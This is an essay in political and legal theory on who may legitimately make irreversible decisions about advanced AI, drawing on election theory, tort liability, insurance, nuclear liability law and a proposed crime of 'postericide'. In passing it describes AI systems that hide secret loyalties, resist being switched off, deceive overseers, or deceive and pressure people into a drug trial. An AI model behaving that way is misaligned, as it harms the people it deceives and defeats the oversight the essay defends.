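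Andrae builds on the American pragmatists Charles Sanders Peirce and John Dewey, who modelled the search for good beliefs and policies on scientific inquiry. On this view, a policy is an experiment, and a society learns by dropping policies that fail. People can still learn from an irreversible policy, but they can't apply the lesson to the policy itself, where they most need it. Such a policy also narrows what Andrae calls the option space, the range of aims and means from which later generations can choose.

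Both theses are comparative, so they don't imply that irreversible decisions are illegitimate. Some irreversible decisions are good. The eradication of smallpox was meant to be permanent, and hardly anyone thinks governments should have kept the disease in circulation so that later voters could decide whether to eradicate it.

Andrae's worry has most force when permanence is itself the purpose of a decision. Politicians may want a lasting legacy, or may want to constrain successors who disagree with them. Andrae cites a 1989 economic model of this behaviour by Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson, who gave Margaret Thatcher's reforms and the settlement policy of Israel's Likud governments as examples. A government has the strongest motive to make its policy permanent when it expects to lose the next election, which is also when its opponents, who are about to win, would be harmed most by that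 permanence.

### Electing a dictator, or an AI system

A majority can also give away the power to decide. Jefferson wrote that "an elective despotism was not the government we fought for", and most democratic theorists agree that a dictator has no right to rule even if he won a fair vote. Proceduralists, who think that a fair procedure makes a decision legitimate, have trouble explaining why. They also have to explain why a majority may give judges the last word on constitutional rights, which takes power from later majorities too. Waldron thinks either both are legitimate or neither is, and he opposes both.

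Charles (2013), in *The Proceduralist Case for Judicial Review*, tries to separate them. He treats both as practically irreversible transfers of power, and argues that such a transfer needs a stronger justification than an ordinary law. It is legitimate only under three conditions:

1. The majority gives up only issues that a procedure other than majority vote can properly settle.
2. The new procedure is fair.
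3. The new procedure suits the decisions it will have to make.

In his view, judicial review passes because it gives courts a limited set of questions about rights. An ideal constitutional court is neutral and treats people alike whoever they are, and its open and principled reasoning suits these questions. A dictator fails on every count because he takes over questions that a majority may not give away, his procedure is unfair, and it suits few of the many things he will decide.

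The same conditions are a useful test for handing authority to AI systems. A parliament might let a system decide planning applications under rules that parliament can change. That looks more like judicial review, and whether it is acceptable would depend on how fairly the system treated applicants. If parliament gave a system final authority over defence, the budget and the development of further AI, that would be much more like electing a dictator.

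Supporters of such a transfer would say that the system is wiser and more impartial than any despot. If true, this would help with fairness and suitability, but not with the condition about which issues a majority may give away. The claim would also be hard to verify, because the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe would let a system look neutral until an important decision arose. Unlike a dictator, who eventually dies, an AI system might also rule indefinitely.

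Charles's test applies only to decisions, however. In the gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, no majority votes to give up power, and each small handover might pass the test even though all of them together would fail. Someone would have to judge the handovers together while the process could still be stopped.

### Every decision leaves something behind

The obvious objection is that no decision is fully reversible, so a view that forbade every irreversible effect would forbid government altogether. Raising a speed limit causes deaths that no later parliament can undo, and a school reform that is later cancelled has still taken up part of some children's schooling.

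Part of Andrae's answer is that people can undo a decision by creating a situation as good as the original, even if it isn't identical. His example is the listed railway station in Stuttgart, which stood in the way of a vast rebuilding project. Once workers have pulled it down, a faithful copy would serve nearly as well as the original.

This reply works for buildings but not for the dead, who have no equivalent. A better reply is that the view concerns what later *majorities* can choose. The victims of the higher speed limit have suffered an irreversible loss, which is a serious reason against it, but the next parliament can lower the limit again and has as many options as before. Many decisions do narrow later options somewhat, so the remaining question is one of degree. Bangert complains that Germany's one-sided transport policy has left the country hardly able to respond to climate change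 and crowded cities, but he thinks outright prohibition is justified only to avoid particularly large risks.

### Constitutions bind later majorities too

Most democracies have constitutions that a simple majority can't change, and most people accept them. Some go further. Germany's has principles that can't be amended, and Andrae notes that the first constitutions of Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Arkansas contained provisions that were to stay "forever inviolate". One objection to the view is that if earlier generations may bind later majorities in this way, no general rule can forbid it.

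All three of those states have since replaced their first constitutions, which suggests the reply that constitutional rules bind people only as long as enough of them accept the rules. Hohnerlein remarks that no legal norm can exclude a revolution, and that the constitutions of Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador provide a legal way to replace them. But a radioactive waste dump or an AI system that nobody can switch off doesn't depend on anyone's continued consent.

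Hohnerlein finds it easier to justify entrenching the democratic process and the rights that secure respect for individuals than entrenching cultural traditions or economic policy. A rule that protects free elections stops later majorities from abolishing them but keeps their other options open. On this reasoning, a constitutional ban on handing final authority to an AI system would be among the easier rules to defend entrenching, although it too would bind people who never voted for it.

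### The advantage of the status quo

A ban on irreversible decisions favours people who prefer the status quo, because it lets a minority stop a change by calling it irreversible. German teaching material on hubbs.schule points out that if "questions of survival" are exempt from majority rule, someone has to decide which questions those are, and a minority that may decide this for itself has a permanent veto. Keeping things as they are can also have irreversible effects. Zürn argues that on climate and public debt, majorities who benefit from current arrangements already block necessary changes at the expense of later generations.

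One compromise is to allow irreversible decisions but require more than a simple majority, say two-thirds. Those who lose the vote still get no chance to reverse the decision, but parties that normally alternate in government have to agree to it. The decision would therefore probably have survived the next few elections anyway, so its permanence harms the losers less. However, supermajority requirements still let a minority block any change to the status quo, as Hohnerlein points out. He also denies that broad agreement behind a constitution entitles its makers to entrench whatever they like.

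Requiring a legislature to approve an irreversible decision twice, with a general election in between, might answer the losers' complaint more directly. Sweden's parliament has to approve constitutional amendments this way. The rule would give the minority one real chance to win before the decision took effect. But the delay could last years, which supporters of an AI project would find hard to accept while rivals carried on. Neither kind of voting rule gives a vote to foreigners or the unborn.

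The alternative is to keep the prohibition absolute but apply it only to decisions that would end people's capacity to decide things together. Bangert borrows a similar formula from Jonas, for whom good statesmanship keeps future statesmanship possible. The narrower rule would forbid electing a dictator or giving AI systems authority that nobody could take back. It would permit the speed limit, the railway station and even the nuclear waste, because a country with a waste problem can still govern itself. The rule would no longer cover one of the cases for which West German critics wanted it, but the objection that it favours the status quo would be much less serious.

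Even the narrow rule needs a threshold of probability, just as the demand for removable leaders does. Voters set that threshold, and those who are outvoted may never get another vote.

Extinction is a hard case for the theory. The argument from later generations is that we must not take away their choices, but if everyone dies, there are no later generations to deprive. That argument fits a permanent dictatorship better, because people would be born into it. The argument about losers covers both cases, since the outvoted minority is alive at the time of the vote and would never get its next election. But it doesn't apply to a unanimous vote, so anyone who thinks a unanimous humanity would still have no right to risk its own extinction needs another reason.

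## The view that selection and public reasons can replace later sanctions

The demands for removable leaders and revisable decisions both make the right to decide depend on what people can do afterwards. Other theorists pay more attention to what happens beforehand, and think a decision can be legitimate because suitable people made it and gave good reasons for it in public. On this view, a later penalty is only one of several things that may support legitimacy. If these theorists are right, the loss of every forum would not by itself show that nobody had the right to decide.

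### Choosing people who would act well anyway

Voters can use an election to punish an incumbent or to pick whoever they expect to govern best. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (1999), in *Elections and Representation*, call these the "accountability" and "mandate" views of elections. Fearon (2012, first published in 1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, contrasts punishing poor performance with selecting "good types", politicians who would do what voters want even without a threat. Fearon, too, includes sanctions in his definition of accountability, so under that definition a good type partly substitutes for accountability.

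Voters who look ahead have trouble punishing politicians, because they will always choose the candidate they expect to do better, whatever happened last time (summarized in Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu 2018). If a mayor has neglected the flood defences but her only rival seems even worse, voting her out would punish her but probably leave the voters worse off. She may foresee that they will keep her, and then the threat of losing office doesn't restrain her. This conflict between punishing and selecting disappears if politicians differ in whether they misbehave when they get the chance. Misconduct then reveals that the mayor is the kind who does, so voters who dismiss her are also selecting a politician they expect to behave better.

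The political scientist Jane Mansbridge built a theory of representation on this idea, most fully in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2009). In her model, voters put their effort into choosing the right person and then mostly leave her alone. In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, Mansbridge (2005) gives two conditions for this to work. The representative must already want roughly what the voters want, for reasons other than their threats. The voters must also have good information about her motives, or about a pattern of past conduct that reveals them.

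Mansbridge also thinks sanctions do some damage. The prospect of re-election pushes politicians towards short-term gains, and people who already want to do good work tend to do less of it under tight control. She cites a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, in which people solved puzzles in three sessions. Deci paid some of them during the second session only. In the third, with the experimenter out of the room, those he had paid solved fewer puzzles than those he had never paid. The result suggests that outside incentives can weaken an existing motive, although solving puzzles is very different from governing.

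A model by the economist Eric Maskin shows how elections can make a well-meaning official act badly. Let G be what she gains from taking the action she prefers, R the perks of office and β the weight she gives to her next term. She will take the popular action now, even if she thinks it wrong, when

β × (G + R) > G

because winning another term is worth more to her than being right in this one. If the popular action is right 60 per cent of the time and her own preference 80 per cent, she is right 60 per cent of the time in her first term and 80 per cent in her last, or 70 per cent on average. A judge with the same preferences, whom nobody can vote out, is right 80 per cent of the time throughout. But the judge's advantage depends entirely on that 80 per cent. If her aims differ from the public's often enough to bring it below 60, people would do better to vote on the question themselves.

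Mansbridge, the best-known defender of selection, would keep some sanctions. Her lecture *Against Accountability* (2010) describes a core of selection with a periphery of sanctions, and the periphery has to be larger where a regime is more corrupt. She also wants voters to be able to remove a representative fairly easily if her aims diverge from theirs. The claim that selection can *replace* later sanctions therefore goes further than Mansbridge does.

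Mansbridge's theory still fits AI developers in one respect. In her 2008 working paper for the article, she argues that selection is efficient when the people in charge face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. The leaders of an AI project may well be in this position, since nobody can list in advance every choice they will face.

### Explaining a decision to the people it binds

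Mansbridge expects officials to explain themselves even if nobody is about to punish them, and ideally to listen to the response. Mark Philp, in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability* (2009), disagrees with Bovens and counts answerability alone as accountability, but their disagreement is partly about what the word means. What matters for legitimacy is how much answerability can achieve without sanctions.

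Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, thinks that giving public reasons can do a great deal to hold officials accountable, and that elections do less than people suppose. A voter has one vote to judge hundreds of decisions, so an election can hardly hold anyone to account for a particular one. Staszewski still considers elections essential, but he argues that a specific policy is legitimate to the extent that officials support it with reasons about the public good that free and equal citizens with different interests could reasonably accept.

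This requirement restrains officials in several ways. They can't openly defend a policy by saying it will make their friends rich, so they may have to drop it. Their factual claims have to fit the available evidence. Giving a reason also commits an official to applying the same principle to the next case or explaining why that case is different. For example, a developer that halts one system because it resisted being switched off would need a good explanation for releasing another that did the same.

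Officials owe these reasons to everyone a decision may affect, including foreigners and people not yet born. This is a considerable advantage over elections when the decision could harm the whole world. But it is hard to find out whether people not yet born would accept the reasons.

One objection is that leaders may give public-spirited reasons for selfish decisions. Staszewski replies that critics can assess an argument without knowing the motive behind it, and that insincere arguments are usually easier to attack. This is often true. If a chief executive who wants to win a race says that her company is the safest one to lead it, outsiders can ask for her evidence whether or not she is sincere.

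Staszewski's answer to the complaint about missing sanctions is less helpful for irreversible decisions. He points out that an explanation exposes officials to criticism and gives their opponents grounds for a lawsuit. American courts can strike down an agency's rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or if its explanation contradicts the evidence. Opponents can also keep pressing for a change of policy indefinitely. Much of his confidence in reasons comes from his view that policy-making is fluid and provisional. In an accountability gap, the lawsuit and the later campaign are both impossible. The only checks left are the need to give reasons at the time and any power a court has to stop the decision before it takes effect.

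### Punishing on behalf of other people

In *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007), Jennifer Rubenstein considers people who are too weak to punish those with power over them. Refugees can't dismiss the charity that feeds them, but a donor can withdraw its money if the charity treats them badly. Rubenstein calls this surrogate accountability, in which a third party sanctions the powerful on behalf of people who cannot. She regards it as second best. A surrogate may misunderstand what the refugees want or have purposes of its own, but the charity still faces a possible sanction.

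Surrogates can sometimes impose sanctions when the people harmed cannot. If a group used AI to seize one country, foreign governments could sanction the group on behalf of that country's people, provided that those governments remained strong enough. But after human extinction, there would be no one left to act as a surrogate.

Someone could represent the possible victims beforehand. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how public bodies treat the interests of people not yet born and make recommendations to them. A similar office for AI could demand reasons from a developer, and a legislature could give it the power to refuse permission. This would be valuable, but the office would decide whether the powerful may act at all, whereas the surrogate Rubenstein describes punishes them for what they have done. If the office wrongly gives permission, nobody can punish it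 afterwards either.

### A duty to prevent catastrophe

Good leaders who give plausible reasons can still make a disastrous decision. The philosopher Fabienne Peter used to think that democracy was the only possible source of legitimacy, but changed her mind partly because of climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic. In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Peter (2023) holds that failing to take the measures needed to protect a population from a potential catastrophe is "a distinct source of illegitimacy", and a government can fail in this way even with the voters' full support.

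Peter holds that the permission to make a binding decision depends on what people can know, and that it can pass from one body to another as this changes. Where someone can reliably identify the right decision, their knowledge determines what may legitimately be done. Her example is Flint, Michigan, where the tap water was found to be highly toxic. Once the problem and its remedy were clear, no elected government could legitimately ignore them. Where experts disagree about the right response, as they did two years into the pandemic, the decision returns to the political will, usually through a democratic vote. Peter thinks this is the normal situation in politics.

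Unlike the argument about outvoted minorities, her theory can explain why humanity might have no right to risk its own extinction even if everyone agreed to it. If the evidence clearly showed that an AI project would probably kill everyone, the permission to build it would lapse, however many people had voted for it. The decision would be illegitimate when the leaders made it, whether or not anyone survived to judge it.

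The same duty does not favor inaction, so it can also count against blocking a project. If an engineered virus were spreading and the evidence clearly showed that only a new AI system could design a vaccine in time, a government that banned the system would be failing to protect its population, and the ban would violate Peter's principle.

Neither case is much like the current dispute about advanced AI, in which informed people disagree about the dangers of both building it and holding back. On Peter's theory, the decision therefore returns to voters or their representatives. Each side then has a motive to exaggerate how clear the evidence is, because clear evidence would override the vote.

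In *Democracy, Legitimacy and Expertise*, a master's thesis on Peter's book, Hollebrandse (2025) argues that high-impact decisions should not be left to the political will if expert authority is possible. He wants ordinary citizens to identify, question and control the experts, and experts to test what citizens contribute, so that more questions get answers that deserve deference. For AI, this supports doing the research before voting. The argument doesn't establish how long a country should wait for agreement if waiting is also dangerous.

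Peter mostly discusses states and their own citizens. A duty owed only to a state's own population could even support a gamble that protects one country but endangers the rest, so a theory for AI would have to extend the duty to everyone at risk.

### Emergency action and later approval

A duty to prevent catastrophe may require someone to act before anybody can give permission. Abraham Lincoln faced this problem in April 1861, when Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter while Congress was not in session. He blockaded southern ports, enlarged the army and navy, and allowed commanders to suspend habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court review their detention. Some of these powers arguably belonged to Congress. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled in May that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, but Lincoln continued to allow the suspensions.

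Lincoln called Congress into special session and explained his actions in a message on 4 July. He wrote that he had taken his measures to raise troops, "whether strictly legal or not", in response to popular demand and public necessity, and had trusted Congress to ratify them. On 6 August Congress approved his orders concerning the army, navy and militia. It did not expressly authorize him to suspend habeas corpus until 1863.

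Congress had real power to refuse Lincoln, since it controlled the money and could impeach him, but it was a weaker forum for holding him to account than those powers suggest. Nearly all the members from the seceding states were absent, so many of the people he had acted against had no say. The war was also well under way, and a refusal would have left soldiers in the field without clear legal authority.

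The legal scholar Oren Gross developed a general theory of such cases in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). Under his extra-legal measures model, officials may break the law if they believe this is necessary to protect the public from a calamity, but they must openly admit what they have done. The public then decides whether to ratify it. Voters might re-elect the official or a jury might acquit her, but she could also lose office or go to prison. Gross prefers this to stretching the law to permit whatever the emergency seems to require, because the law then keeps that broader meaning after the emergency ends. He expects uncertainty about the public's verdict to make officials hesitate.

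That uncertainty nearly disappears if the worst outcome would wipe out the public. Suppose a leader illegally launches an AI system to forestall a hostile rival, with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. She can expect a grateful public to ratify her decision if it succeeds, and nobody will be left to condemn it if it fails. Any public that votes on her conduct will therefore have seen the gamble succeed, so she can be almost sure before she starts that the vote would go her way. This might reassure a leader who doubted her own judgement, which is the opposite of what Gross intended.

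Gross's model works much better for an official who illegally *stops* a project. If she orders a data centre to shut down and turns out to be wrong about the danger, its owners can sue her and voters can remove her. Losing the research may do serious harm, but somebody can usually resume it. The model would also need substantial changes to cover the head of a private company, who has no public office to lose and whom the public did not choose to protect it.

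### A decision with no record behind it

Selection usually depends on past performance. Voters can judge a finance minister by her previous budgets, and patients can ask how many operations a surgeon has done. Nobody would have such a record for the first decision to let AI systems design their own successors. If that decision went wrong in the worst way, there would be no later one, so nobody could use the result to choose better people. Mansbridge requires a "verifiable reputation" for competence and honesty, and it is hard to see how anyone could have one for a decision nobody has made before.

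Defenders can reply that we regularly judge character by smaller decisions, such as whether a company's leaders delayed a profitable product because of a safety test or reported an error they could have hidden. Suppose half of the candidates to lead an AI project are careful and half are reckless, and that careful people handle a small safety decision well 95 per cent of the time and reckless people 70 per cent. After ten good decisions in a row, the odds that a candidate is careful grow by a factor of (0.95 ÷ 0.70)¹⁰, or about 21, which raises the probability from 50 to about 95 per cent.

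The calculation assumes that reckless people behave differently from careful ones even when little is at stake. If reckless candidates also handle small decisions well 95 per cent of the time, because they know a regulator will notice mistakes, the probability stays at 50 per cent after ten good decisions. This is a serious difficulty because we need to know how a leader would act without fear of punishment, and somebody could have punished her for nearly all of her past decisions. The most useful evidence would come from occasions when she thought nobody would find out, or when doing the right thing hurt her more than any penalty would have.

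Character may also be less stable than the reply assumes. Mansbridge warns that even perfectly honest officials can come to value their agency's mission more than an informed member of the public would. Founders of an AI company who believe they must reach advanced AI before someone worse does are at obvious risk of this, and their sincerity would make the shift harder to detect.

Even a reliable test of character would help only if the right people used it. Voters choose governments, but directors and investors choose the heads of AI companies and may well prefer someone who moves fast. Mansbridge notes that election campaigns tend to select people who want to win. Commercial competition could do the same, particularly if cautious people leave or lose their funding. The selection model therefore supports public control of irreversible AI decisions more than control by the companies' present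 leaders. But it supports public control only if voters know enough about the candidates, and Mansbridge considers campaigns poor sources of information.

### Reasons that nobody can check

Public reasons don't need a track record, which makes them more promising for a decision without precedent. But outsiders have to be able to check them. If a developer says its tests show that a system is safe but keeps the tests secret, people can examine the logic of the claim but can't check whether it is true. Staszewski says that a patently false explanation could eventually be disproved, but if the decision is irreversible, that may happen too late.

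Some secrecy is justified. Details of how a system found weaknesses in a power grid could help an attacker, and a full account of its design could help a reckless competitor catch up. But a leader with weak evidence can give the same reasons, and outsiders will have trouble telling the difference.

The natural reply is to require publication before the decision. Mansbridge doubts that people negotiate well in front of an audience, and prefers officials to publish their reasons and the facts behind them instead of opening every meeting. US Supreme Court justices, for example, deliberate in private but publish the facts and reasons for their rulings. An AI developer could likewise keep its internal arguments private while publishing its test results, its estimate of the risk and the findings that would make it stop. Outside evaluators could examine whatever is too dangerous to publish.

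Publication also has to leave enough time for an answer. Mansbridge suggests that citizens who collect enough signatures could force a public hearing, where the officials responsible for an unpopular policy would have to answer questions. A petition could also trigger an assembly of randomly chosen citizens, she suggests. She had existing policies in mind, but a legislature could require the same steps before an AI project went ahead. That would give leaders a reason to take the questions seriously while their answers could still change the decision.

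A hearing of this kind moves explanation, questioning and judgement to a time when the forum certainly exists. It can't move the punishment for a bad outcome, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. If the leaders can go ahead despite giving poor answers, the public learns something about them but is no safer, so the hearing needs to include the power to block the decision.

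## The view that penalties can be imposed before the outcome

Some legal scholars think that punishment, like explanation, can come before the outcome, because the law can penalize people for the risk they take. On their view, the accountability gap matters less if a court can impose the penalty when someone takes the risk or when a smaller accident reveals it.

The law already lets a court convict a man who drove home drunk and hit nobody. The court hears his explanation, judges his conduct and takes away his licence, so he is fully accountable for the risk he took. If the law treated the leaders of an AI project the same way, a court could sanction them for risking the worst outcome, even though nobody could sanction them after it happened.

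### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they risk

The legal discussion starts from a problem described by the economist Steven Shavell (1986). In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, he asks how people behave when they could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

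Let x be the cost of the precautions a company takes, p(x) the chance of an accident given those precautions, L the harm and y what the company owns. Society does best if the company chooses the x that minimizes x + p(x) × L. But a company that must pay for any accident it causes, and cares only about money, will minimize x + p(x) × y, because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose an accident would do 1 billion dollars of harm, and a safety system costing 800,000 dollars would cut its chance from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The system prevents 5 million dollars of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if a company with only 100 million dollars is liable however careful it was, the system saves it just 500,000 dollars in expected liability, and it won't buy it. The company might buy the system under a negligence rule, which makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. If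 a court would count the system as reasonable care, buying it removes the company's whole expected liability of 1 million dollars, which is more than the system costs. Shavell therefore concludes that the problem is less severe under negligence.

Extinction is the extreme case of this problem, because no court could collect anything afterwards, however much the company owned. Negligence rules don't help either. They encourage care by letting careful companies avoid liability, and here there would be no liability to avoid. Deterrence also weakens at much lower levels of harm. Weil observes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets.

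Shavell considers the possible remedies: compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, liability for parent companies or shareholders, direct safety regulation and criminal punishment. He finds a flaw in each and suggests that a combination would probably work best. Most proposals for AI are versions of these remedies, but one is new.

### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes using punitive damages to "pull forward" the liability that a developer would face for a catastrophe if anyone could collect it. Tort law lets people sue for harm that isn't a breach of contract. Successful plaintiffs normally receive compensatory damages to make up for their loss, and courts sometimes add punitive damages, usually for especially bad conduct.

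Gabriel Weil's main example of a near miss is an AI system that a company puts in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. A few hundred of them fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and its makers couldn't have been sure beforehand that its deception would be so limited. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he argues that the makers should pay for the worse outcomes they risked as well as for the harm they caused.

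The calculation needs three numbers. Let c be the chance that the conduct causes a loss nobody could be made to pay for, V the value of that loss, and n the chance that the same conduct causes an ordinary accident that ends in court. The extra damages D for each ordinary accident are then

D = (c × V) ÷ n

Suppose that a developer's conduct has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an ordinary accident and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing an uncompensable loss worth 100 trillion dollars. The expected uncompensable loss is 100 million dollars. Since the developer will end up in court only 1 time in 1,000, the damages for each ordinary accident must include an extra 100 billion dollars for the developer to face the full expected cost.

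A company worth 50 billion dollars can't pay that, so Shavell's judgment-proof problem returns at the level of the near miss. The company's expected penalty is 50 million dollars, half of what it should be. The scheme still reduces the problem a great deal, since without it the company would face no liability for the worst outcome. The size of the remaining problem depends mostly on n. If ordinary accidents were ten times as likely, the penalty for each would be 10 billion dollars, which the company could pay. So the scheme works better the more often a system fails in small ways.

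A company can also respond by preventing lawsuits without preventing the catastrophe. For example, a company able to pay the whole 100 billion dollars might have the option of spending 20 million on a filter that halves the number of ordinary accidents but leaves the 1 in 1,000,000 chance of disaster unchanged. The filter would save 50 million dollars in expected damages, so the company would buy it. The public would then face the same risk of disaster, with fewer accidents to warn of it. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that this could happen. He proposes making the extra damages depend heavily on how much preventing the accident would also have reduced the larger risk. The extra damages would then be small for an accident that a filter would have stopped and large for one caused by a system that deceives its overseers. This is the right correction,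 but it requires the jury to estimate yet another number.

Weil (2024) thinks that liability requires the authorities to know less than regulation does. A regulator has to know which precautions will make a system safe, and Weil doubts that anyone knows this yet. Under liability, the developer has to find out, and may wait six months for better tools. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, he therefore rejects the view that lawsuits should only fill gaps until regulation arrives.

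The proposal suits companies much better than states. If a government took over AI development, it could decide whether anyone was allowed to sue it, and taxpayers would pay any damages. Weil isn't sure that such damages would make officials more careful. The threat of losing office probably influences them more.

### Insurance, bonds and fees in advance

If a company worth $50 billion can't pay $100 billion in damages, the obvious remedy is to require it to carry insurance. Weil suggests that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a system might do and require that much coverage before release. The developer could release the system if it found an insurer that would sell it the policy at a price it could afford. According to the announcement of his talk at Harvard College (2026), he now wants the required coverage to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

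Compulsory insurance would also restrain leaders who disregard penalties because they think the danger is negligible. An insurer uses its own estimate of the risk and loses money if that estimate is too low. The leaders would have to convince someone with no stake in the project's success that the danger is small.

But insurance can make companies less careful. In Shavell's example, an electricity company worth 200 million dollars has to buy a 1-billion-dollar policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't see how well the company trains its operators, the company may skimp on training, since the insurer will pay for any accident. Without the policy, the company would have had its own 200 million dollars at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, similarly finds that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens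 the incentive when they can't. An insurer can check whether an AI developer has bought security equipment or passed an outside test, but will find it much harder to see whether managers discourage researchers from reporting bad results.

Insurers, like the companies they insure, will never have to pay for human extinction, so premiums that reflect their expected costs include nothing for that risk. Insurers will charge for it only if the law adds damages for near misses, so compulsory insurance depends on something like Weil's scheme. However, courts in New York and California generally refuse, on grounds of public policy, to let insurers cover punitive damages. Legislatures there would have to change this rule before the two measures could work together.

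The policies needed may also be too large for insurers to sell. Weil says in the AXRP interview that liability policies tend to stop at around 10 billion dollars, which would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at the 10 million dollars that American regulators use for a life. A policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying out 100 billion dollars would cost about 100 million dollars plus the insurer's expenses. A company worth 50 billion dollars could easily afford this, but there may be no insurer able to provide it. Geistfeld (2026) adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that the cost of insurance can make strict liability harm the people it is supposed to protect.

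A bond avoids the problem of collecting the money, because the company deposits it before starting and loses it if things go wrong. American coal companies have posted bonds since the 1970s to guarantee that someone will restore the land after mining. But a deposit as large as the possible harm would shut out many companies that could pay for the *expected* harm. Shavell makes this objection to minimum asset rules, using the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about 100,000 dollars. A bond hardly works as a penalty for extinction, because the people who lost the deposit would be dead. It would restrain a developer mainly by tying up money. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a 50-billion-dollar bond costs 2.5 billion dollars a year.

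In theory, the state could use a simpler charge and bill the developer for the expected uncompensable loss, 100 million dollars in the example, before it goes ahead. Any large developer could pay, and the charge wouldn't depend on a near miss or a surviving court. Weil, who used to argue for carbon taxes, explains why he doesn't want the same thing here. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a tax office only has to count tonnes. But two AI systems of the same size can pose very different dangers, and a tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one. He also points out that if officials could measure the danger accurately in advance, they could simply decide whether to allow the system.

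This is a good argument against relying on a fee alone. Still, a developer whose system gives no warning before it fails would never owe damages for near misses but would have to pay a fee, even if its amount were a crude guess.

### What nuclear law promises to pay

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability (2025)* calls it the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, while admitting that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. In the 1950s, American electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without affordable insurance, and no insurer would cover the worst accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes how the Act pays for an accident today:

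1. The owner of the plant carries 500 million dollars of private insurance for the site.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute, up to 158 million dollars per reactor. This adds about 15 billion dollars.
3. A surcharge of 5 per cent can raise the contribution to 165.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to a little over 16 billion.
4. Beyond that, Congress has to decide whether to pay more, and the Act doesn't provide the money.

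Congress deliberately capped what each nuclear company could owe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says that this limit helped to attract private investment. In effect, the cap made reactor owners judgment-proof above a fixed amount. Congress has extended the arrangement to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

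The European version, under the Paris Convention, is smaller. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law (2026)* lists its three layers as at least 700 million euros from private insurance, 500 million from the state and 300 million from the member states together. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen (then about 190 billion dollars), more than ten times the American fund.

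The insurance seems to work reasonably well within its limits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* finds that the American nuclear insurance pool works hard to price the risk at each site, and succeeds for the risk it bears, but its policy limits protect it from catastrophic losses. The second layer is the most interesting part for AI because it gives every reactor owner a reason to worry about how the others behave. AI developers could be made to watch each other in the same way if each had to contribute after any developer's accident. But with five developers instead of 95 reactors, each would owe 20 billion dollars towards a 100-billion-dollar award.

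Crediting liability with the safety of nuclear plants would be a mistake. Weil himself says that liability there isn't really meant to change incentives and that the United States relies on detailed regulation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* raises another difficulty, that people may dispute what counts as an AI incident. The Price-Anderson model shows that a government can organize payment for a bad accident, but its top layer is a promise that Congress will consider the matter, and in an accountability gap there is no equivalent body to keep such a promise.

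### A crime that is complete before any harm

A rich enough developer may decide to take a risk and pay the damages, but a criminal law forbids the conduct altogether. The prospect of prison can also frighten executives whose company would pay any fine for them. In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime, postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

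The conduct must be of a type that creates or worsens what she calls an extinction mechanism, a process that would quickly reduce the human population, or kill everyone within a short time, if it continued. Near extinction in her sense doesn't depend only on how many people are left. A small population living in conditions that let it reproduce reliably isn't near extinction, while eight billion people might be if something were about to kill them all.

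The crime requires either intention or recklessness. An intentional offender acts in order to impose the danger, while a reckless one knows that the danger is impermissible and goes ahead anyway. Including recklessness matters a great deal for AI, because hardly anyone at an AI company intends to kill everyone. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, which would not cover a developer who knowingly risks that outcome without intending it.

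McKinnon models the offence of postericide on drunk driving. A prosecutor has to show only that the driver had more than the permitted amount of alcohol in his blood, not that this particular driver was likely to kill someone. Legislators set that limit by looking at how often drivers with different levels of alcohol cause deaths. Postericide would likewise be complete once the offender had acted, so courts could try the offender while courts still existed. International criminal law has no crime of endangerment, but McKinnon points to torture as a partial precedent because the offence depends on the conduct and not on a further outcome.

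Her proposal also identifies a forum. She borrows the legal philosopher Antony Duff's idea that criminal law calls people to answer to their political community, and extends that community to humanity. Someone who endangers humanity would answer to people alive now as well as to those not yet born. Because the living can hold the trial, it doesn't have to wait for the victims Offe described, whose reproaches nobody alive today will hear.

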